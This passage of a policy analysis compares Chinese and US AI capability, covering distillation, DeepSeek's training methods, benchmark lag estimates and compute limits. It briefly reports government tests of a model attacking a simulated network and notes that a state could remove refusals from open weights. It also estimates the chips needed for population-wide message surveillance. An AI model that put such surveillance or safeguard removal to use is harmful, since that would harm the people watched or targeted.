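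China rejected the accusation. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li say the agencies published no evidence. The foreign ministry also dismissed the claims, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that they made no specific commitments.

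### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Even ten billion tokens of another model's output would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. But a small number of good examples can have a large effect in post-training, which needs much less text. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. Distillation therefore mainly spares a developer from producing expert data and working out how to teach a skill. It saves much less of the compute for pre-training.

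Training on the outputs of American models also cannot explain improvements in model design, because a model's answers do not show how its maker arranged the network. DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts must have come from papers, from people or from its own research. Nobody has published a direct test comparing two otherwise identical Chinese models, one trained with American outputs and one without. The evidence therefore better supports calling such training an important factor than calling it the main reason.

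American companies can slow distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. The three agencies recommend that companies look for unusual accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillers. Altered responses could make stolen data much less useful, but legitimate customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers.

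Legal action is less promising. When the US company Micron accused China's Fujian Jinhua of stealing memory-chip secrets, Jinhua sued Micron for patent infringement in China, and a court there blocked sales of 26 Micron products, according to CSIS. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants the government to treat the extraction of model capabilities as industrial espionage. This would increase the penalties but would not make Chinese courts enforce them.

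### Researchers and theft

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that is missing from papers, such as which promising ideas failed and which settings work in a large training run. The new employer gets this knowledge immediately, but it becomes dated as the researchers' former colleagues make further progress. Yao Shunyu, for example, is a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Leading companies can slow this transfer by paying people enough to stay and by limiting how many of them know a complete training recipe.

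CSIS describes DeepSeek's technical team as almost entirely educated and trained in China. Some of the company's expertise came from finance, since its parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses AI for trading. High-frequency traders compete to act nanoseconds sooner, so they learn to get the most out of their computers and networks. US laboratories also recruit from the industry for this skill.

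A thief can take methods or a model's weights. A stolen document may save months of experiments, as a new colleague would. Stolen weights give the thief a complete model without any training compute, and copying a file of V4-Pro's size takes hours. The thief is behind on that model only by the time it took to steal it, but still needs chips to run it, and data and methods to build the next one. Companies can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them.

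The House committee claims that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking tools, rented US chips, foreign memory and model capabilities stolen from American laboratories. Because the claim combines all four, it does not show how far China would fall behind if it lost only the stolen capabilities. The committee also uses "steal" to include conduct that current law may not cover.

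### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company that made important discoveries with limited hardware. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several methods that reduce the compute or memory a model needs:

- **Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and a router chooses eight of them. The idea is older than DeepSeek, but routers tend to overload some experts and neglect others. The usual remedy was to penalise imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers an overloaded expert's selection score slightly after each training step and raises an underused one's.
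- **Latent attention.** As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, and these fill up the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs them when it needs them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the saving at up to 93.3%, which means the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much text.
- **8-bit training.** V3 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H800 can process these twice as fast, and they take up half as much memory. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works for an extremely large model.
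- **DualPipe.** This schedule lets chips calculate while they exchange data. It is especially useful on the H800, with its slower links.

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations to train as V3, though it would probably have performed better.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and calculated the cost at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

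| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek states in its report. It also does not list the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned to reason. The US agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, while CSIS thinks DeepSeek was clear about what it counted. Many commentators nevertheless treated the figure as the full cost of building such a model.

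CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the stated cost of V3. SemiAnalysis also estimated that they had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 28,000 H100s, so the V3 run used roughly 7% of the companies' total. The rest was available for experiments, trading and DeepSeek's users. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, but its A100 figure is consistent with reports that High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 by mid-2022, before the first chip controls.

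### What came after V3

V4 needs less computation and memory to process long texts, and *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026), a paper by other researchers, explains how. Some layers merge every few tokens in memory into one entry and look up only the most relevant entries. Others compress the text much more heavily but use all the resulting entries. With a million tokens in memory, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the storage for keys and values. The savings are smaller for short texts. DeepSeek compressed this storage further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026).

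DeepSeek may have had better chips for V4 than for V3. A model begins training with random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generated them. Unemployment Labs found traces of these numbers in finished models. The traces in V4 and Kimi K3 matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while those in V3 matched the older Hopper generation. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It cannot show where the chips were or prove that they were also used for training. DeepSeek could still have used Huawei chips for later stages of V4's training, as Reuters reported.

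Unemployment Labs estimates that if DeepSeek used Blackwells for the whole run, V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 H100e. That is a small cluster for a leading developer. V4 is therefore evidence that DeepSeek can invent efficient methods with few chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could manage without restricted chips.

Know-how now flows both ways between China and the United States. CSIS reports that American researchers reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers, and that US companies were already adapting the methods, many of which it describes as the new state of the art. China's commerce ministry says that many US companies have also distilled Chinese models. A method that DeepSeek publishes may help American companies more than it helps DeepSeek, because they can apply it on many more chips.

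### How scarce compute limits experiments

Chinese researchers describe compute as their main constraint. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. He added that Chinese companies used most of their compute to serve existing users, while OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research.

When the company with less compute also uses a smaller share of it for research, the gap in research compute is larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research. If the Chinese company can spare only a fifth of its own, the American one has 25 times as much for experiments.

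DeepSeek's training runs have also grown slowly. Training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, using 49 billion parameters for each of 33 trillion tokens. That is three times as many operations as V3 took 16 months earlier, while the largest runs worldwide have grown about fivefold a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs".

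DeepSeek is trying to make its software work on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. It reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next model (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

Scarcity probably affects which problems Chinese researchers choose more than how inventive they are. Some commentators argue that it has made them more inventive, but CSIS responds that American companies were pursuing efficiency too, and that DeepSeek's gains roughly continued the existing trend. DeepSeek's best-known methods deal with slow links, limited memory and the cost of each token. Yao said Chinese researchers excel at getting the most out of a few chips, but are unwilling to take the risks needed to define "the next paradigm". A company with few spare chips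 also has less room for failed experiments.

### Whether the routes are closing

Leading companies now publish less about their methods, and some do not release their best models, so outsiders cannot distil them. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), warned in January that the gap with the United States might be widening for this reason, which public comparisons could miss because they leave out unreleased American models.

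Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both offline. The company had already limited Mythos to a small group because of fears about cyberattacks. The restrictions were temporary, but they showed that the US government was willing to cut off a commercial model within days of its release. They also cut off users in allied countries.

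A permanent ban would still be hard to enforce against intermediaries, because a company that sells a model to millions of people cannot easily tell which of them will pass the model's answers on. Keeping a model private works better but means giving up the revenue from selling it, so a company has a strong reason to release a model once competitors have something similar.

Closing these routes would mainly limit what China can learn in the future. Chinese laboratories would keep the papers they have read, the models they have downloaded, the examples they have collected and the researchers they have trained. Unlike chips, this knowledge does not wear out, though it becomes less useful as the field advances. If restrictions meant that China's compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year instead of 8, China would need 25 months instead of 13 to close a tenfold gap without new chips.

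## How far behind the leading Chinese models are

In 2026 the best Chinese models were between one and eight months behind the best public American ones, depending on the model and the test. Analysts usually estimate the gap by giving every model a score and finding when an American model first scored as high as the newest Chinese one.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. American models led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. That score is uncertain by about two points either way. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points equal almost two months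 of progress.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the strongest open-weight models had been only four months behind since January. They trailed by an average of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. American models had therefore probably been improving faster than 14 points a year, so the shorter lag does not mean that the open-weight models were closer in capability.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

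chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI then found the values that best fit the results and converted them to a scale like that of chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, was similar to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

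The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and dated each open-weight model from the day its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

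Moonshot had already been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and that date is more relevant to what a Chinese company can build. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured how far an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was behind the US frontier. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, using the analyst's own preliminary score for K3.

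| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
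| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. The tests in DeepSeek's own report put V4-Pro about two months behind. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its list of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public. One of these, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

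*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A developer can train a model for a public test, and distillation can also raise its score if a stronger model's answers cover the same skills. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the leading models. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 96%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.AI for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

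Estimates that express the gap as a percentage are especially hard to interpret. A gap in test scores can shrink simply because the leader is close to the maximum, even if the rival is as many months behind as before. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3% by October.

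The mix of tests explains most of the difference between the two results for Kimi K3. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at coding. It is weaker at mathematics, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 therefore considers the Intelligence Index a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general capability.

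Rankings based on user preferences can differ just as much. In July, K3 led every American model in WebDev Arena, which ranks models on how well they build attractive web pages. Agent Arena ranks models on longer tasks, using evidence such as whether users confirm that a task is finished, complain or have to correct the model. K3.1 Pro came 13th there, based on more than 17,500 real sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Two weeks earlier, it had come second on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This suggests that K3.1 Pro is further behind on long tasks than on most benchmarks, though its rank can't be converted into a lag in months because one American company can hold several of the places above it. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a somewhat longer lag on long hacking tasks than on short ones (Clark, 2026,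 *Import AI 465*).

Most comparisons also leave out cost. Many models can solve harder problems by generating more text before they answer, which uses more inference compute. In its agent tests, CAISI limited how much text each model could process. It also compared the cost of running V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

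V4-Pro's lag therefore doesn't come with a general cost disadvantage. But in scaling01's judgement, K3 seems to generate more text than American models to reach the same answers. In a country short of inference chips, a model that needs twice the computation per task can do only half as much work.

### Models that companies keep private

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test. The true lag depends on when each company first had a model with the capability:

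true lag = public lag + time the American model stayed private − time the Chinese model stayed private

Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company released it to a limited group on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, was released to the public on 9 June. Anthropic may therefore have had this capability three and a half months before the public did. The gap could be shorter, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic described in April. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have newer, unreleased models that are more capable.

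Chinese companies also withhold some capabilities and model weights. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the model's public score on tests of this ability understates what Moonshot can build. Comparisons of open-weight models leave out Chinese models available only as a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

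Little is known about how long Chinese companies keep finished models private before release. The delay at American companies is better documented and, for Mythos Preview, long. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the lag between public releases, perhaps by one to three months.

### The lag that the compute gap predicts

The delay formula can be checked against V4-Pro and GPT-5, which CAISI found to be about equally capable. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24, so DeepSeek needed 6.8 times less compute to reach the same level. Because this ratio uses what DeepSeek actually spent in 2026, it already includes any growth in the company's budget. The predicted delay depends on how fast the compute requirement falls:

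| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months |
| 6 times | 13 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 18 times | 8 months |

The observed lag was eight months. That matches an 18-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is faster than the 6- to 10-fold fall that seems plausible for a country with good access to methods and data.

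Uncertainty about GPT-5's training compute could explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's estimate of that compute implies a rate of 18, but the rate would be 6 if OpenAI used half as much and 50 if it used twice as much.

Unreleased models could also explain it. Suppose OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-5 three months before GPT-5's release, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro as soon as it was ready. The true delay would then be 11 months, and the implied rate would be about 8 times a year, which is within the plausible range.

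A third possibility is that catching up really is faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. The median in MIRI's study of catch-up was a factor of 16 a year, close to the 18 found here. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what China develops itself and what it gets from the United States. Among the American contributions, they list smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and American models that help Chinese researchers, and they consider distillation especially important.

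Distillation and borrowed methods can raise the rate. Smuggled chips may have made the training run possible, but they cannot explain this result, because the calculation already counts the operations DeepSeek performed on them.

The prediction is too long by a wider margin at the national level. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the fivefold gap in national compute implies a lag of 11 months, but Epoch AI measured four months in early 2026. Part of the reason is that national totals include compute for customers and experiments, so individual training runs can be closer in size. Easy public tests also make the lag look shorter. The average lag on CAISI's broader tests is six to eight months, and accounting for unreleased models adds one to three more. The total of seven to 11 months removes most of the difference.

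### Whether the lag will grow in 2027

The main reason to expect a longer lag is hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 unless it gets more foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI companies also have less to spend on the next generation of models, because they earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

American companies may also gain from having more users. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert (2026) argues that companies with closed models could pull ahead by continuously training them on user feedback. But he was surprised that these companies' larger budgets had not already widened their lead.

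A wider compute gap may lengthen the lag only modestly. If the national compute ratio rose from 5:1 to 6:1 or 7:1, as Rhodium Group projects for 2027, the lag would grow by one to two months under the formula. Doubling the ratio would add about four months if the compute requirement falls by a factor of 6 to 10 each year.

Forecasts based on trends in test scores conflict. On Epoch AI's index, the analyst scaling01 found that Anthropic was improving by 18 points a year, even excluding Mythos Preview, while Moonshot was improving by 14. If both trends continued, Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow by almost three months a year. But Z.AI was improving by 16 points a year, faster than OpenAI. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends continued, but scaling01 does not trust this forecast because of the index's mix of tests.

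The same analysis also predicted when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. The trend for all leading Chinese models pointed to March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release, and the trends for Moonshot and Z.AI pointed to late December 2026. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, about six and a half months after that release. On the index that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which is nearly equal to Mythos Preview, so by this measure Moonshot caught up two months earlier than its trend predicted.

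## What a country with less computing power can still do

If a Chinese model roughly matches the best American model of six months ago, how much a government can do with it still depends on how many copies the government can run. Breaking into one company's network might take a single copy working for a day, while having AI agents do much of an economy's office work could take more chips than China has.

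A state can easily afford the hardware to run one copy of an advanced model. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, and Forkast notes that anyone who has them can run the model on machines cut off from the internet. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three servers with eight H100s each can store the weights and leave room for the text the model is working on. China's 1.5 million H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, have enough memory for about 60,000 copies.

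| Use | Rough inference needed | What more compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on one computer network | One copy for hours or days | More attempts and more targets |
| Weapons research | A few servers for each research group | More designs to test |
| Targeting and planning aids | Small models on drones and vehicles, some servers at headquarters | Wider coverage |
| Reading a whole population's messages | Tens of thousands of H100e | Better models, and video as well as text |
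| AI agents across an economy | Millions of H100e | More work done |
| Mass research by AI | As many chips as the country can spare | More experiments at once |

### Hacking

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven.

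Each attempt needs little inference compute. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt on this network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

An attacker can therefore make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. But the simulated network has no defenders, so an attacker there loses nothing by setting off an alarm. A real company that noticed the first failure might block the other 21 attempts.

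More attempts also help less when a task is far beyond the model. The two institutes tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, even though Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that in Moonshot's tests before the October release, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for K3. A version trained with the removed material solved 90.5%.

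Moonshot ran this test itself, and the scores can't be compared with those from the Chrome test. The company says K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models. But it ran the same test on K3 and K3.1 Pro only three months apart. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, so the gain did not require a new pre-training run.

Removing the material makes the public weights less useful to criminals, at least until somebody trains the skill back in. It limits the Chinese government less, because Moonshot has already trained the stronger version. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, also scored 85.7%.

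### Military purchases and military use

Most public evidence about AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from notices inviting companies to bid for contracts. A notice is good evidence that a unit wanted something, but a supplier may never have delivered it.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing notices from 2023 and 2024. Chinese military units wanted systems to detect ships and submarines, advise commanders, help choose targets and make deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None of the notices was for a major weapons system, but the collection leaves out classified purchases.

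Some of these projects need very little hardware. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in China. McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of notices for US-designed AI hardware, but they cannot tell how much of it the PLA uses.

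The PLA relies on commercial developers for its models. In May 2026 it sought software that could work with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access. It also sought DeepSeek for a cyber training range where personnel could practise "intelligent attack". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees that includes these notices. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

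Signed contracts are better evidence than notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that firms with no declared state ownership had won 764 AI-related military contracts. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers based mainly on Huawei chips.

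There is less evidence of actual use, and most of it comes from the users or sellers:

- The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military support vehicle in February 2025 that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchase records, could not establish whether all the products they described existed.
- A senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in aircraft research.
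- The *PLA Daily*, the military's own newspaper, described in September 2026 a flight simulator that gives fighter pilots a tactical assessment after each virtual battle.

The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) says DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems. Contracts and trials make some integration likely, but they do not show how widely the PLA uses DeepSeek or whether it works in combat.

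Field equipment can use much smaller models, which need no data centre once trained. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone and help with targeting even if the drone lost contact with its operators. According to AsiaOne, military researchers also ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea.

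Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Chinese military researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation found that DeepSeek models sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and complained that tests had used too few cases.

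Nvidia told Reuters that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the public requests are small enough to make it plausible. Military researchers still seem to like Nvidia's chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend.

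Much less is known about biological and chemical weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but refusals matter mainly for individuals without expert help. A state already employs specialists, and it can run the weights itself and remove the refusals. The test therefore does not measure how much the model would speed up a state weapons programme.

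### Surveillance

China's police have started testing language models, but most of the public evidence is about pilot projects. The Jamestown Foundation describes projects that use DeepSeek to analyse video of faces, vehicles and crowds, combine case files and advise officers. But local police mostly use it to draft documents, and their work still depends heavily on staff. In a related research project, a Chinese university with close ties to the arms industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a small model that classifies social media posts.

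A larger system would be affordable. Suppose China's government wanted a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of 1.4 billion people:

1. That is 7 trillion tokens a day.
2. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and performs about two operations per parameter, or roughly 10^11 operations per token. The total is about 7 × 10^23 a day.
3. An H100 running at 35% of its rated speed performs about 3 × 10^19 operations a day.
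4. The job therefore takes about 23,000 H100s, or 1.3% of the compute in China.

Most messages would not need such a large model, so the real cost could be much lower. Video would cost more. In both cases, the government would also need access to the data and enough police to act on the results.

### Work that needs millions of chips

Controls on chips have not stopped China from building strong models. Lennart Heim explains why in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a country with much less compute can still set enough aside for one important training run.

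With less computing power, a country can support fewer leading developers, train fewer models at once, try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Heim compares AI agents to virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's computing power. He estimated that the United States could field about ten times as many as China, but his figures for their shares of total computing power, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio of about six to one.

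Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they did not. Even so, the gap in models looks much smaller than the gap in compute. China has about four times America's population, so a fivefold gap in total compute is about a twentyfold gap per person.

Chinese developers already feel this shortage. Alibaba's Lin Junyang complained that meeting daily demand took up most of the company's compute, eWeek reported in January 2026. ChinaTalk's model of Chinese demand gives a similar picture, with about three-quarters of the necessary chips used to serve users and the rest to train models.

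A large workforce of agents would greatly increase that demand. If 100 million agents ran on a model the size of V4-Pro and each wrote 20 tokens a second, they would need about 2 × 10^20 operations a second. Chips are much slower at writing text than reading it, because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory. If an H100 achieves 10% of its rated speed, the workforce would need about 2 million H100s, which is more than all the computing power in China. The United States has roughly 14 million H100 equivalents and could run the workforce on a seventh of its computing power.

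If better algorithms make inference three times as efficient each year, the same workforce would need about 700,000 H100s after one year and 220,000 after two. China could then run it, but American companies could use the same efficiency gains to run more agents or better ones.

This shortage makes it harder for China's government to use AI the way it wants. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Small models can do some of that work, such as controlling a robot or inspecting parts on an assembly line, but agents that write software or run long research projects need far more compute.

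By releasing open-weight models, Chinese companies can gain users abroad without supplying the chips. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States. This weakens Heim's argument that scarce compute limits China's influence over AI in other countries. But Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had not paid a Chinese developer, so such users do little to finance new chips.

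### Whether a government can pool scattered chips

A government short of chips could try to supply one important project by taking them from many owners. In an emergency, China could do this under its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation and requires owners to comply. In peacetime, officials can pressure companies through permits, contracts and state banks. Beijing has already used such influence to hold back imports of Nvidia's H200.

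These powers do not cover the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. The other 1.8 million H100e are in China, but they include many types of chip. The H800s and smuggled chips, which are the most suitable for a large training run, total at most about 570,000 H100e.

Combining different chips in one training run is difficult. The chips have to exchange results after every step, so the slowest ones hold up the rest, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software. A planner would probably get more from giving each type its own job. A run on Huawei's chips alone would still be very large. Heim estimated that 300,000 Ascend 910Cs would match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had made 610,000 of these chips by the end of 2025, so a cluster that size would use about half of them. It would have roughly three times the computing capacity of Huawei's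 data centre at Horinger in August 2026.

Moving chips to one site takes time, because the site needs power and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, not much less than Horinger's 170 megawatts. A government that didn't want to wait could link the data centres where the chips already are, but the network between them would then be the main constraint.

For example, suppose ten sites with 10,000 H100s each train a model as large as V4-Pro. Each update uses 60 million tokens, divided equally among the sites:

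1. A site needs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations for its share. At 35% of rated speed, this takes half a second.
2. The sites then have to combine their results. With 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, a site has 3.2 terabytes to send.
3. Over a connection of one terabit per second, sending it takes about 26 seconds. The chips would spend 98% of their time waiting.
4. If each site makes 500 updates of its own before exchanging results, it computes for about 250 seconds and waits for 26. The loss falls to less than 10%.

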